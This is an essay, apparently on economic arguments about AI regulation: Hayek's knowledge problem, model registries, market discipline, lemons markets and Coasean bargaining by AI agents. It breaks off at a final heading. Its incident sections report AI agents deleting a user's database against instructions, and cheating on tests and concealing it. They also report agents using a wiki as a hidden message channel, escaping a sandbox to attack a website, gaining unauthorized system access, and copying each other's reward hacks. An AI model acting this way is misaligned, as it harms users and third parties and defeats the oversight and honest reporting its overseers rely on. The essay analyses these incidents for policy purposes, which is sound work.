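Knowledge of how people use AI is scattered, as Hayek would expect. A doctor knows what a model recommended and what happened to the patient, but the model's developer may never learn the outcome. Far fewer people know how a model was trained, how it performed in tests or what an unreleased version can do. Hadfield writes that private companies hold most of this knowledge, protected by trade secret law, confidentiality agreements and employees' duties not to disclose it. Even companies that publish their models' weights often keep the training data and methods secret.

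She contrasts this with older technologies. A regulator or professor can buy a car, crash it, take it apart and analyze it with physics and chemistry that anyone can study. Patents also require inventors to explain how their inventions work. Few outsiders can afford to build a frontier model for study. They can test one through its public interface, but they cannot tell how often real users ask a given question, which filters shaped the answer, or whether the company has changed the model since. The company also gains some of the knowledge scattered among users, because it has records of millions of conversations while each user sees only their own.

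Knowledge about unreleased AI models is concentrated in a few companies, which is close to the reverse of the problem of dispersed knowledge that Hayek described. In his example, when tin runs short, its price rises and every user can respond. But when a developer finds in private tests that an unreleased model can break into banks' computer systems, it has made no trade, so no price changes and the banks learn nothing. Rivals, customers and insurers know no more than the regulator. The companies have good commercial reasons to keep this knowledge secret, but a legal duty to disclose can overcome that obstacle.

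Some of the knowledge does not exist yet. Hadfield gives the example of a model that researchers trained further on insecure computer code. The model learned to write such code, but it also began advising people unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman, and nobody fully understands why. Depp is right that people often discover such things only by experiment, but this experiment was a researcher's test, so the discovery did not require harm to customers.

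The federal government sees only what AI companies agree to show it. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to CAISI for security testing, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. California, by contrast, requires large developers to regularly send the state confidential summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish if they keep the full versions for five years.

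### Hadfield's registry of frontier models

Hadfield wants a national registry to close this gap. She first proposed it with two colleagues, as Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, and *AI Model Registries* (2024) later worked out the design in more detail. Anyone who wanted to deploy a frontier model in the country would first have to disclose:

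- its size, measured by the computing power and data used in training and by its number of parameters;
- the nature and sources of the training data;
- the tests the developer has run on its behavior and safety;
- what the developer knows about its capabilities and risks.

Under the 2023 proposal, developers would not have to meet a standard or run any particular test. They would face penalties for fraud or serious omissions, but only the government would see their filings, as with tax returns. The proposal set the threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. Hadfield explains that the threshold marks the limit of what the government knows about the technology and is not an estimate of where danger begins.

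Buyers would do much of the enforcement. Employers already have to check that a recruit is allowed to work in the country, and banks have to check that a business applying for a loan is registered. Similarly, a company that bought a model or its services would face penalties if it failed to check that the model was registered. Hadfield suggests that software might check this each time a customer's program calls the model. A foreign developer would then have to register to sell, and officials could quickly stop sales of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. She leaves open whether a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers should have to check.

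The disclosure half of the proposal avoids the knowledge problem because it covers facts that one identifiable party already has. But a developer that runs few tests has little to disclose, so the duty could discourage testing. Hadfield expects the opposite, since companies would need good internal records to comply. Officials who could compare filings would at least notice that one developer had skipped a test its rivals had run. The registry as she describes it also covers models that companies deploy to others, so it could miss a dangerous model that a developer keeps for its own use. California's confidential summaries may catch such a model.

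The power to suspend a registration is harder to defend on Hayek's terms, because an official who could use it at will would have the kind of discretion he rejected. A statute could meet his objection by listing the grounds for suspension and letting the developer challenge the decision in court.

### The NBER chapter on AI and central control

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's original case for decentralization. They use the property-rights theory of the firm, which holds that no contract can cover every eventuality, so whoever owns an asset decides what happens to it in situations the contract doesn't cover. Ownership also gives a person more bargaining power when the parties divide the proceeds, and so affects how much effort that person puts in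 beforehand.

Their example is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. Let *v* be the extra value that a little more of this effort produces when she works with headquarters and her own café. Two other numbers matter:

- λ, which is at least 1, is the factor by which *v* grows when headquarters coordinates both cafés;
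- α, between 0 and 1, is the share of *v* that she could produce on her own.

The parties split the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each of them the average of what they add to every group they might join. If headquarters owns both cafés, the part of the manager's incentive that depends on ownership is λ*v*/6. If she owns her café, it is *v*/6 + α*v*/2, because she could walk away and run it alone. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to:

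λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always works harder when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold central ownership produces more in total. If a manager alone could produce a fifth of the value (α = 0.2), coordination would have to raise the return on her effort by more than 60 percent.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then suppose that each café is worthless without local knowledge that only its manager can hold. Owning the cafés would now give headquarters no extra incentive and would take away the manager's fallback, so she should own hers. This is Hayek's conclusion in modern economic terms. But if AI can record what the manager knows, headquarters can acquire that knowledge along with the café, and the threshold above applies again. They give the example of Walmart, whose central data team can now know more about a store's customers than a shopkeeper on the spot.

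The amount of information that headquarters can process matters too. If there are *N* similar cafés and headquarters can keep track of only *K* of them, central ownership is sure to do better when:

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, a headquarters that can follow ten of them needs coordination to multiply returns about twelvefold. If AI lets it follow all 100, coordination needs to raise returns by just over 20 percent.

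The chapter also describes conditions that still favor decentralization. People on the spot may be better than machines at reading faces and at handling rare cases with little data. They can also react when a distant decision-maker would be too slow, which matters most in turbulent periods. Competition law, privacy law and professional licensing can keep decisions dispersed, as can people's preference for a human judge or therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

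Their evidence fits the theory but doesn't really test it. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell its stores when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The share of US retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Most of this decline happened before modern AI, and falling transport costs or cheaper credit for large chains might explain part of it.

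The model also doesn't account for safety. It adds up only the gains to headquarters and the managers, so central control could be the most profitable arrangement for a company and still endanger people outside it.

### Boettke on knowledge that markets create

The economist Peter Boettke denies that a planner could collect the relevant knowledge even with unlimited computing power. In *Markets and Machines*, he and Giguère reply to Jack Ma of Alibaba and the complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer, who both hope that computers will make it possible to steer the economy much better. They argue, as Schmidtz does, that bargaining creates the information in prices. They add that an entrepreneur's guess about a new product becomes knowledge only when customers buy the product or refuse it. They also argue that AI can search only past data for patterns, and that many future tastes and technologies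 are not in that data.

This is a good objection to planning a whole economy but a weaker one to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument. A planner who replaced the market would have no market left to learn from, but a centralized company like Walmart can keep learning because it still faces competitors, sets prices and finds out what shoppers will pay.

Boettke's argument also applies to only one side of AI regulation, the benefits lost to a rule. Testers do not need a market to investigate whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, because the answer does not depend on what anyone will pay. But nobody can count the inventions a rule prevents, as Hayek warned. Regulators can therefore measure some hazards fairly well while they have very little idea what they give up to avoid them, which is a reason to keep rules narrow.

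### Markets that centralize and markets that mislead

Acemoglu made a more political argument in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate. Like Boettke, he rejects the idea that AI could make central planning work. He points out that even a planner with perfect information might use it badly. Stalin knew enough about Ukraine's harvests to take the grain and leave millions to starve. Acemoglu is more worried that AI will centralize information inside the market. If most people get their information from the same model, the scattered judgments that Hayek valued become less independent. Control of data also makes it harder for new companies to enter. He concludes that people who want decentralization may need regulation to preserve it.

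Acemoglu described the field as a duopoly of Google and Microsoft, but the list of companies now submitting models for federal testing suggests that he was too pessimistic. Still, there are far fewer developers than the thousands of tin users in Hayek's story. Acemoglu's conclusion supports rules that help competitors, such as merger control or a right to move one's data to a rival. It gives less support to expensive compliance duties, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

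Markets with many participants can also mislead. In a VoxEU summary of their paper *Friedrich Hayek and the Market Algorithm* (2017), Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi admire Hayek's view of prices as messages but argue that it undermines his confidence in free markets. If people take a rising price as a sign that somebody knows something, speculators will buy in the hope of a further rise. Their purchases push the price up, which the next buyer takes as further evidence. The price can then drift far from the level that real scarcity would justify, and borrowed money makes the eventual fall worse. Hayek implicitly assumed that profit-seekers will usually steady the market.

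The information cascade models they cite do not need prices. A hospital might choose an AI system because 20 other hospitals use it. If most of those hospitals reasoned the same way, the 20 adoptions may reflect only one or two evaluations. The choices of the millions of users whom Depp trusts to govern AI could likewise provide much less information about safety than millions of independent evaluations would, especially when developers hold the test results. An AI system's popularity is therefore poor evidence of its safety. Governments can also copy one another's mistakes, so this does not show that an agency would do better.

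### What the knowledge problem rules out

Hayek's argument is a strong objection to letting officials choose which uses of AI should exist or how much of each the country should have. It also counts against writing technical methods into a statute, because they will soon be out of date.

Procedure can reduce regulators' lack of knowledge but not eliminate it. US federal agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and invite comments before making it final, which lets hospitals or developers supply facts that officials lack. A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, argues that even an agency that gathered every available fact could not design the best possible rule, because it could not know how the market would adapt. That is a good reason to make rules easy to revise, but a poor reason to have none, since an imperfect rule can still reduce harm.

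The objection has little force against disclosure duties, incident reports, and tests for hazards that researchers already know how to measure. Limits that apply before any harm has happened are harder to defend. Hadfield's example is a requirement that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. Legislators can write that rule without knowing much about AI, but enforcing it before release requires a reliable test, and the science of such tests is still immature. Officials would therefore still have to prescribe a method or accept the developer's. Leaving the decision to the developer would not solve this problem, because the developer has no better science to draw on.

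## Whether customers and reputation correct unsafe AI

Customers know less about an AI model than its developer does, but they can switch to a competitor when the model fails. The Daily Economy essayist relies on this threat to make companies fix their products. For the threat to work, someone has to notice a failure and trace it to a product. Other buyers must then hear about it and be able to switch. The company must lose money, or expect to, and fix the cause.

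In July 2025 a failure at Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools, went through almost all of these steps within days. The investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's AI agent and had told it to make no further changes. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin saw the damage, knew which product had caused it and described it to his large following on X. Rival coding agents were easy to find. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones. The prospect of losing business was apparently enough to prompt this response, though Replit may have lost little.

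Other failures get stuck along the way:

| Step | What it needs | A failure that stops there |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Visible damage, or records that somebody reads | An agent writes code with a security hole that nobody finds for two years |
| Someone traces it to the product | One likely cause | An employer rejects a good applicant after three different programs have scored her |
| Other buyers learn of it | A victim who is free to talk, or a company that discloses | A bank keeps quiet about a loss to protect its own name |
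| Buyers can switch | A comparable rival and a low cost of moving | A hospital has built its record system around one model |
| The company loses money | Victims who are customers, or customers who care about the victims | A fraudster clones a stranger's voice |
| The company fixes the cause | Engineers who understand the fault, and a repair that costs less than the lost sales | A developer can suppress the behavior in tests but cannot find its source |

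If each of the six steps happened nine times in ten, independently of the others, a failure would lead to a repair only about 53% of the time.

Customers and reputation best correct harms that are frequent and visible to paying users. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, mostly unverified. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of them severe and about 79% negligible or minor. Users reported 622 destructive actions but only 15 hidden backdoors. Backdoors may be rare, but users also can't report the ones they don't notice.

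An AI agent can make its own failures harder to see. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and that all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, includes five cases in which an agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. But no agent in the catalogue effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. A developer, or a business that keeps full logs, can do that monitoring, but someone who sees only the finished work cannot.

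Customers may also never hear of a failure that the developer knows about. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks. According to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months without disclosing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. No customer's work suffered, so customers had no reason to complain.

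### A fault that appears once in a million uses

Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake at random, once in a million uses on average. If *p* is the chance of the mistake in one use, a customer who uses the model *n* times sees it at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an AI system makes a particular mistake with probability *p* = one in a million per use, a customer who uses it 1,000 times has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the mistake. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the customer would need roughly 3/*p*, or three million, uses, which would take 3,000 years at 1,000 uses a year.

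A popular model gets far more use than that. If ten million customers each use it 1,000 times, they will see the mistake about 10,000 times, but only about five of them will see it twice. Almost all the others who see it will get a single strange result, which they may blame on bad luck or their own instructions. Comparing rival products is harder still. By the usual statistical standards, a buyer would need more than 20 million uses of each model to tell one that fails once in a million uses from one that fails twice in a million.

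The developer can pool everyone's experience, though even that is difficult. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during security tests. A faulty setup had connected the tests to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed some transcripts in which Claude had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, which no customer could have done, looked again at 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious.

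The calculation assumes that failures occur at random, but many do not. When UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, the model went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had switched off the safeguards that protect ordinary releases, so this rate does not indicate how often customers would see such behavior. The exercise does show that specialists can find in a few dozen runs what ordinary users might never encounter, provided they think to create the right conditions.

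### When buyers cannot see quality

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can fail when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, evenly spread, and 50% more to buyers. Every car ought to be sold, but buyers cannot tell good cars from bad. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. At $750, more owners withdraw, and the average car on offer is worth only about $560 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth less than the price to buyers, so no cars are sold.

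Unlike Akerlof's car owners, AI developers choose how good to make their product. They would therefore keep selling, but would have little commercial reason to pay for safety that buyers cannot see. They may also not know how safe their own model is, in which case honesty alone would not inform buyers.

Akerlof pointed to guarantees and brand names as remedies when buyers can't judge quality. A guarantee costs the seller less on a good product than on a bad one, so buyers can treat the offer as evidence of quality. Several AI developers already promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce, which suggests that they will cover a risk they can estimate. A guarantee against a rare catastrophe would be worth no more than the company's assets.

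A brand protects buyers when the company expects to lose more in future sales than it saves by cutting corners, which depends heavily on the chance of discovery. Suppose a developer can save $10 million by skipping a safety check, but would lose $500 million in future profit if customers found out. On commercial grounds alone, skipping the check makes sense whenever the chance of discovery is below 2%. For rare or delayed faults, the chance can easily be that low.

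### Gray Swan's cheating scores

Buyers can learn from independent ratings what they could not find out for themselves. On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from 17 safety benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut to pass the check on its work instead of doing the job properly. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and counted how often they did this.

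*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes test scenarios that cover 11 software environments, and the testers repeat each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
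|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so buyers should ignore small gaps. The gap between 1% and 50% is too large to ignore, and few customers could have measured it themselves.

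Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. This is sensible, since NIST has found agents solving benchmark tasks with information they were not supposed to have, but it also stops outsiders from checking the questions. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Rankings also vary by hazard. Google's newest models did poorly compared with OpenAI's on cheating but were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Tests of this kind are also unlikely to find very rare faults, since 10,000 runs would have only a 1% chance of exposing a one-in-a-million mistake.

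The tracker is only days old, so nobody yet knows whether its scores affect sales. A fair test would compare sales of models of similar price and ability before and after publication. Buyers have a selfish reason to care about cheating, because they pay for work the agent fails to do. Gray Swan also measures safeguards against chemical weapons, but buyers have much less reason to pay for strong ones, which offer an honest customer little direct benefit and may block legitimate questions.

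Judging by the scores, developers seem to be fixing this fault. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, though Flash may not be directly comparable. The tracker cannot have caused these improvements, because Gray Swan launched it after the companies had released the models. Customers' complaints and the companies' own testing may have helped.

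### Complaints, departures and repairs

In April 2025, user complaints led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and endorsed plainly bad ideas. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began to reverse the update three days after releasing it. Customer feedback had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI later explained that it had given extra weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update because trial users liked it.

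Four months later, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less, and this time many users demanded the old model back. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. In both cases, market discipline quickly gave customers what they wanted, which is not always what is safe for them.

Users can also leave in large numbers. In February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, US removals of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled in a day, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. OpenAI soon amended the agreement to add limits on domestic surveillance. The users were reacting to a widely reported policy, so they didn't have to discover a hidden defect, and they could switch to a rival app in a minute or two.

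A large customer may stay despite a notorious failure. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts. The company deleted posts, apologized and repaired the fault by changing the chatbot's instructions. Within a week, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists measures that he says were very costly to the company commercially, including strong safeguards against biological weapons. Amodei was defending Anthropic's record and had reason to stress the cost. But if he is right, customers did not reward those measures enough to cover it, at least in the short run.

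### What METR could check

For the most serious risks, buyers need someone independent to look inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, is unlikely. In METR's October review of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They put less trust in the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

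The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which includes examples that the public version leaves out. Those examples made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested. The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was accurate or complete. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions.

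METR had better access for its next study, on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, but the public saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had publicly put the speedup at less than a factor of two. According to the consultant Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's private report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

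Outside review of this kind has found weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claims about AI research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. These reviews give customers a better-informed opinion than Anthropic's own, but customers must still take much of the evidence on trust.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Trial and error works only if people survive the error and can still change course. A customer whose agent deletes a file can restore a backup and choose another agent, but switching suppliers after an engineered pandemic would not undo the harm. Anthropic's risk report also treats irreversible threats separately from reversible ones.

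A clean record is also poor evidence that such a disaster is unlikely. If the risk were 5% a year, which most people would find intolerable, there would still be a 60% chance that customers and investors would see ten successful years without a disaster.

Defenders of market discipline can reply that small failures usually come before large ones and warn of them. Aviation supports this. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped. The near miss was a good warning because it had the same cause as the crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the whole industry.

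The rate of small failures can be a misleading guide to the risk of large ones when the two have different causes. Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, the company had taken its falling injury rates as a sign that its plants were safe. An independent panel later pointed out that counting slips and falls is little help in predicting whether a refinery will explode.

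There is some evidence that minor and serious failures in AI agents have a common cause. Cawley (2026) quotes the view that a model's cheating on low-stakes tasks is a sign of larger problems where the stakes are higher. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer, which is a form of reward hacking.

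Warnings help only if someone acts on them. Anthropic attributed its own hacking incidents partly to two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models. The company changed its practices after the incidents.

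Noticing a small failure may not stop it from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when a label marked it as rejected. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on a new one, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

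Serious failures may also occur without smaller ones first. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. In either case, mild behavior so far would not reliably predict later behavior.

Even a timely warning helps only if the developer can still withdraw the product. OpenAI could reverse its flattering update within days because the model ran on its own servers, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

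## Harm to outsiders and private bargaining over it

Market discipline works through customers, so it does little about harms that customers don't feel. Suppose a small business subscribes to a coding model because it is cheap and good, and a criminal uses the same model to break into a hospital's computers. The business still has a product that works well, and the patients whose records leak can't put pressure on the developer by canceling because they aren't subscribers. Better information would not help, since the business could know how often criminals use the model and still renew. Some customers do act for other people's sake, as many did when they deleted ChatGPT over the Pentagon agreement, but few will pay much to protect strangers.

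The patients' loss is an externality, and the developer has little commercial reason to take it into account. Economists have long disagreed about whether the state should put a price on such harm or let the people involved bargain over it. The prospect of AI agents that negotiate almost for free has renewed interest in bargaining.

### Pigou's tax and Coase's reply

The economist Arthur Pigou gave the standard remedy in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), which is to tax an activity by the amount of harm it does to others. A factory whose smoke costs its neighbors $50 a ton pays a tax of $50 a ton, so it cuts its smoke wherever it can do so for less. Officials don't need to know how the factory could run more cleanly, but they do need to know how much harm the smoke does. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, object that regulators cannot know this precisely when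 the harm is uncertain and companies hold much of the information. The objection is stronger for AI than for smoke, because nobody has a reliable figure for the expected harm from releasing an AI model.

Ronald Coase answered Pigou in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He thought Pigou's followers were wrong to see only one party harming another, because stopping the harm also hurts someone. One of his cases was *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879), in which a London doctor built a consulting room beside a confectioner's noisy machinery, sued, and won. Coase argued that if the two men could bargain at no cost, the machinery would run only if it was worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor, whoever won the case. The ruling would determine only who paid. A confectioner who valued his machinery more would pay the doctor to put up with it if he lost, and would keep it running without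 paying if he won.

The Coase theorem holds that people who cause a harm and people who suffer it can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if rights are clear, the parties can find each other and know what the harm costs them, and agreements cost nothing to make and enforce. Coase called costless bargaining very unrealistic. He thought regulation might do better where a harm such as smoke affects many people, but he warned that regulation has its own costs and that doing nothing is sometimes best.

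Externalities are also much more common than smoke and noise suggest. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed this in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986), which deals with effects that pass through prices. When one shopper buys more bread and the price rises slightly, other shoppers lose what bakers gain. These effects cancel out in a perfect market, but not when people lack information or cannot insure against every risk. In Akerlof's used-car market, an owner who offers a bad car lowers the average quality, which lowers the price that owners of good cars can get. A careless AI developer can do the same to a careful rival if buyers can't tell their products apart.

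Greenwald and Stiglitz proved that in such economies some set of taxes and subsidies could almost always make people better off without making anyone worse off, even if the government knew no more than anyone else. They did not prove that a real government would find or adopt those taxes and subsidies.

### A million people and one release

Suppose a developer will earn $10 million by releasing a model, and the release imposes an expected loss of $20 on each of a million people who don't use it, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $20,000 to fraud. Their combined expected loss is $20 million, twice the developer's gain. A Pigouvian tax equal to that loss would stop the release.

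If there is no tax and the developer may release what it likes, the million people have to pay it to hold back. Transaction costs might come to $15 a person. Each then has at most $5 left to offer, which makes $5 million, and the deal fails. At $1 a person they could offer up to $19 million, and any payment between $10 million and $19 million would leave both sides better off. In general, *N* people who each expect to lose *d* and spend *t* on bargaining can stop a release worth *B* only if:

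*N*(*d* − *t*) > *B*

In this example, transaction costs have to fall below $10 a person.

An agreement to add a safeguard may be better than an agreement not to release at all. If the safeguard costs the developer $4 million and cuts each person's expected loss from $20 to $2, a release with it is worth $4 million to society. People could together offer $17 million for the safeguard if transaction costs were $1 per person, but only $3 million, less than it costs the developer, if they were $15.

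These sums assume that everybody pays. Each person enjoys the protection whether or not they contribute, and one missing contribution hardly matters, so each has a reason to free ride by letting the others pay. Even at $1 of transaction costs, the deal fails if more than about 47% of the people stay out. The sums also assume that the million people know who they are. Nobody can list next year's fraud victims, and people who think it will never happen to them will offer nothing.

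The outcome may also depend on who holds the right at the start. If the developer needed everyone's consent, it could afford to pay each person only $10, nobody would accept less than $20, and the release would not happen. If the developer had the right to release, the public would have to pay it at least $10 million to hold back. With transaction costs of $1 per person, the release is stopped under either rule, as Coase predicted. With costs of $15 per person, it goes ahead only if the developer holds the right. Paying developers to hold back also rewards anyone who can credibly threaten a harmful release.

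A rule of consent can also stop useful releases. If the same model were worth $30 million, its value would exceed the total harm. But if transaction costs were $15 a person, the developer would need $35 million to compensate everyone and cover those costs. Even at $1 a person, the last person to sign, whom economists call a holdout, could demand most of the $9 million surplus in exchange for signing.

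### Krier's bargaining agents

Séb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) is the fullest argument that AI will remove these obstacles. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity for the Cosmos Institute. He mainly argues that societies turned to regulators because millions of people could not negotiate with one another, and that AI agents may soon negotiate for them. He also credits Greenwald and Stiglitz's 1986 paper with becoming the intellectual foundation of modern regulation. This gets the history wrong, because Britain passed its Clean Air Act in 1956.

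In his proposal, everyone has a personal agent that learns its owner's preferences in detail, acts only for its owner, and bargains with millions of other agents. It might learn that its owner will put up with loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, or would join a carpool if it added less than ten minutes to the commute. The agent of a family whose child has asthma, for example, sets a high price for driving a diesel truck down their street. A delivery truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of another route, and either pays or goes around. If a neighbor in labor needs to reach the hospital, the other agents lower their prices to clear the road.

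Krier proposes bargaining clubs to deal with holdouts. When a builder wants to put up an ugly building, each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays every member the same amount. Krier argues that members therefore do best by entering their true minimum, since inflating it does not raise their payment and may prevent the deal.

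Paying every homeowner the same price can block a deal that would benefit everyone. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000 to let a builder proceed, and the builder would pay up to $120,000. A deal could benefit all of them, because the three minimums total only $90,000. But a common price that satisfies everyone has to be at least $60,000 each, or $180,000 in total, which the builder won't pay. If the builder splits $120,000 equally, the third homeowner gets $40,000 and is $20,000 worse off. The third homeowner also has a reason to exaggerate, because their figure sets the common price. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990), George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved that when people's valuations are private, the chance that a voluntary, self-financing scheme reaches agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if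 agreement would benefit the group. Faster negotiation doesn't solve this, because people still have reasons to hide what they would accept.

Krier expects some people to exaggerate their claims, so he would tax the amount they claim. He borrows the idea from the economist Arnold Harberger, who wanted owners to declare the value of their own property and pay tax on it. At a rate of 1% a year, a homeowner who claims $10 million to block a building would owe $100,000 a year. People who keep making inflated claims could also lose voting weight in the club. A group that vetoes a project would have to compensate everyone who loses from the veto, such as people who would have paid lower rents.

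The charge would discourage bluffing, but it would also fall on people whose losses really are large. The family with the asthmatic child would pay more than its neighbors for being honest about its losses. Krier says the clubs can be voluntary, but his remedy for holdouts closely resembles a tax, because someone must have the power to collect it from people who refuse to join.

In his factory example, ten thousand residents form a coalition within moments and name the price at which they would accept more pollution. This avoids free riding because the factory has to pay the residents, so each gains by joining. If the factory had the right to pollute and the residents had to pay it to stop, each could save money by staying out. The agents' success therefore depends on an earlier legal decision in favor of the residents.

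### What Krier concedes and what he leaves to the state

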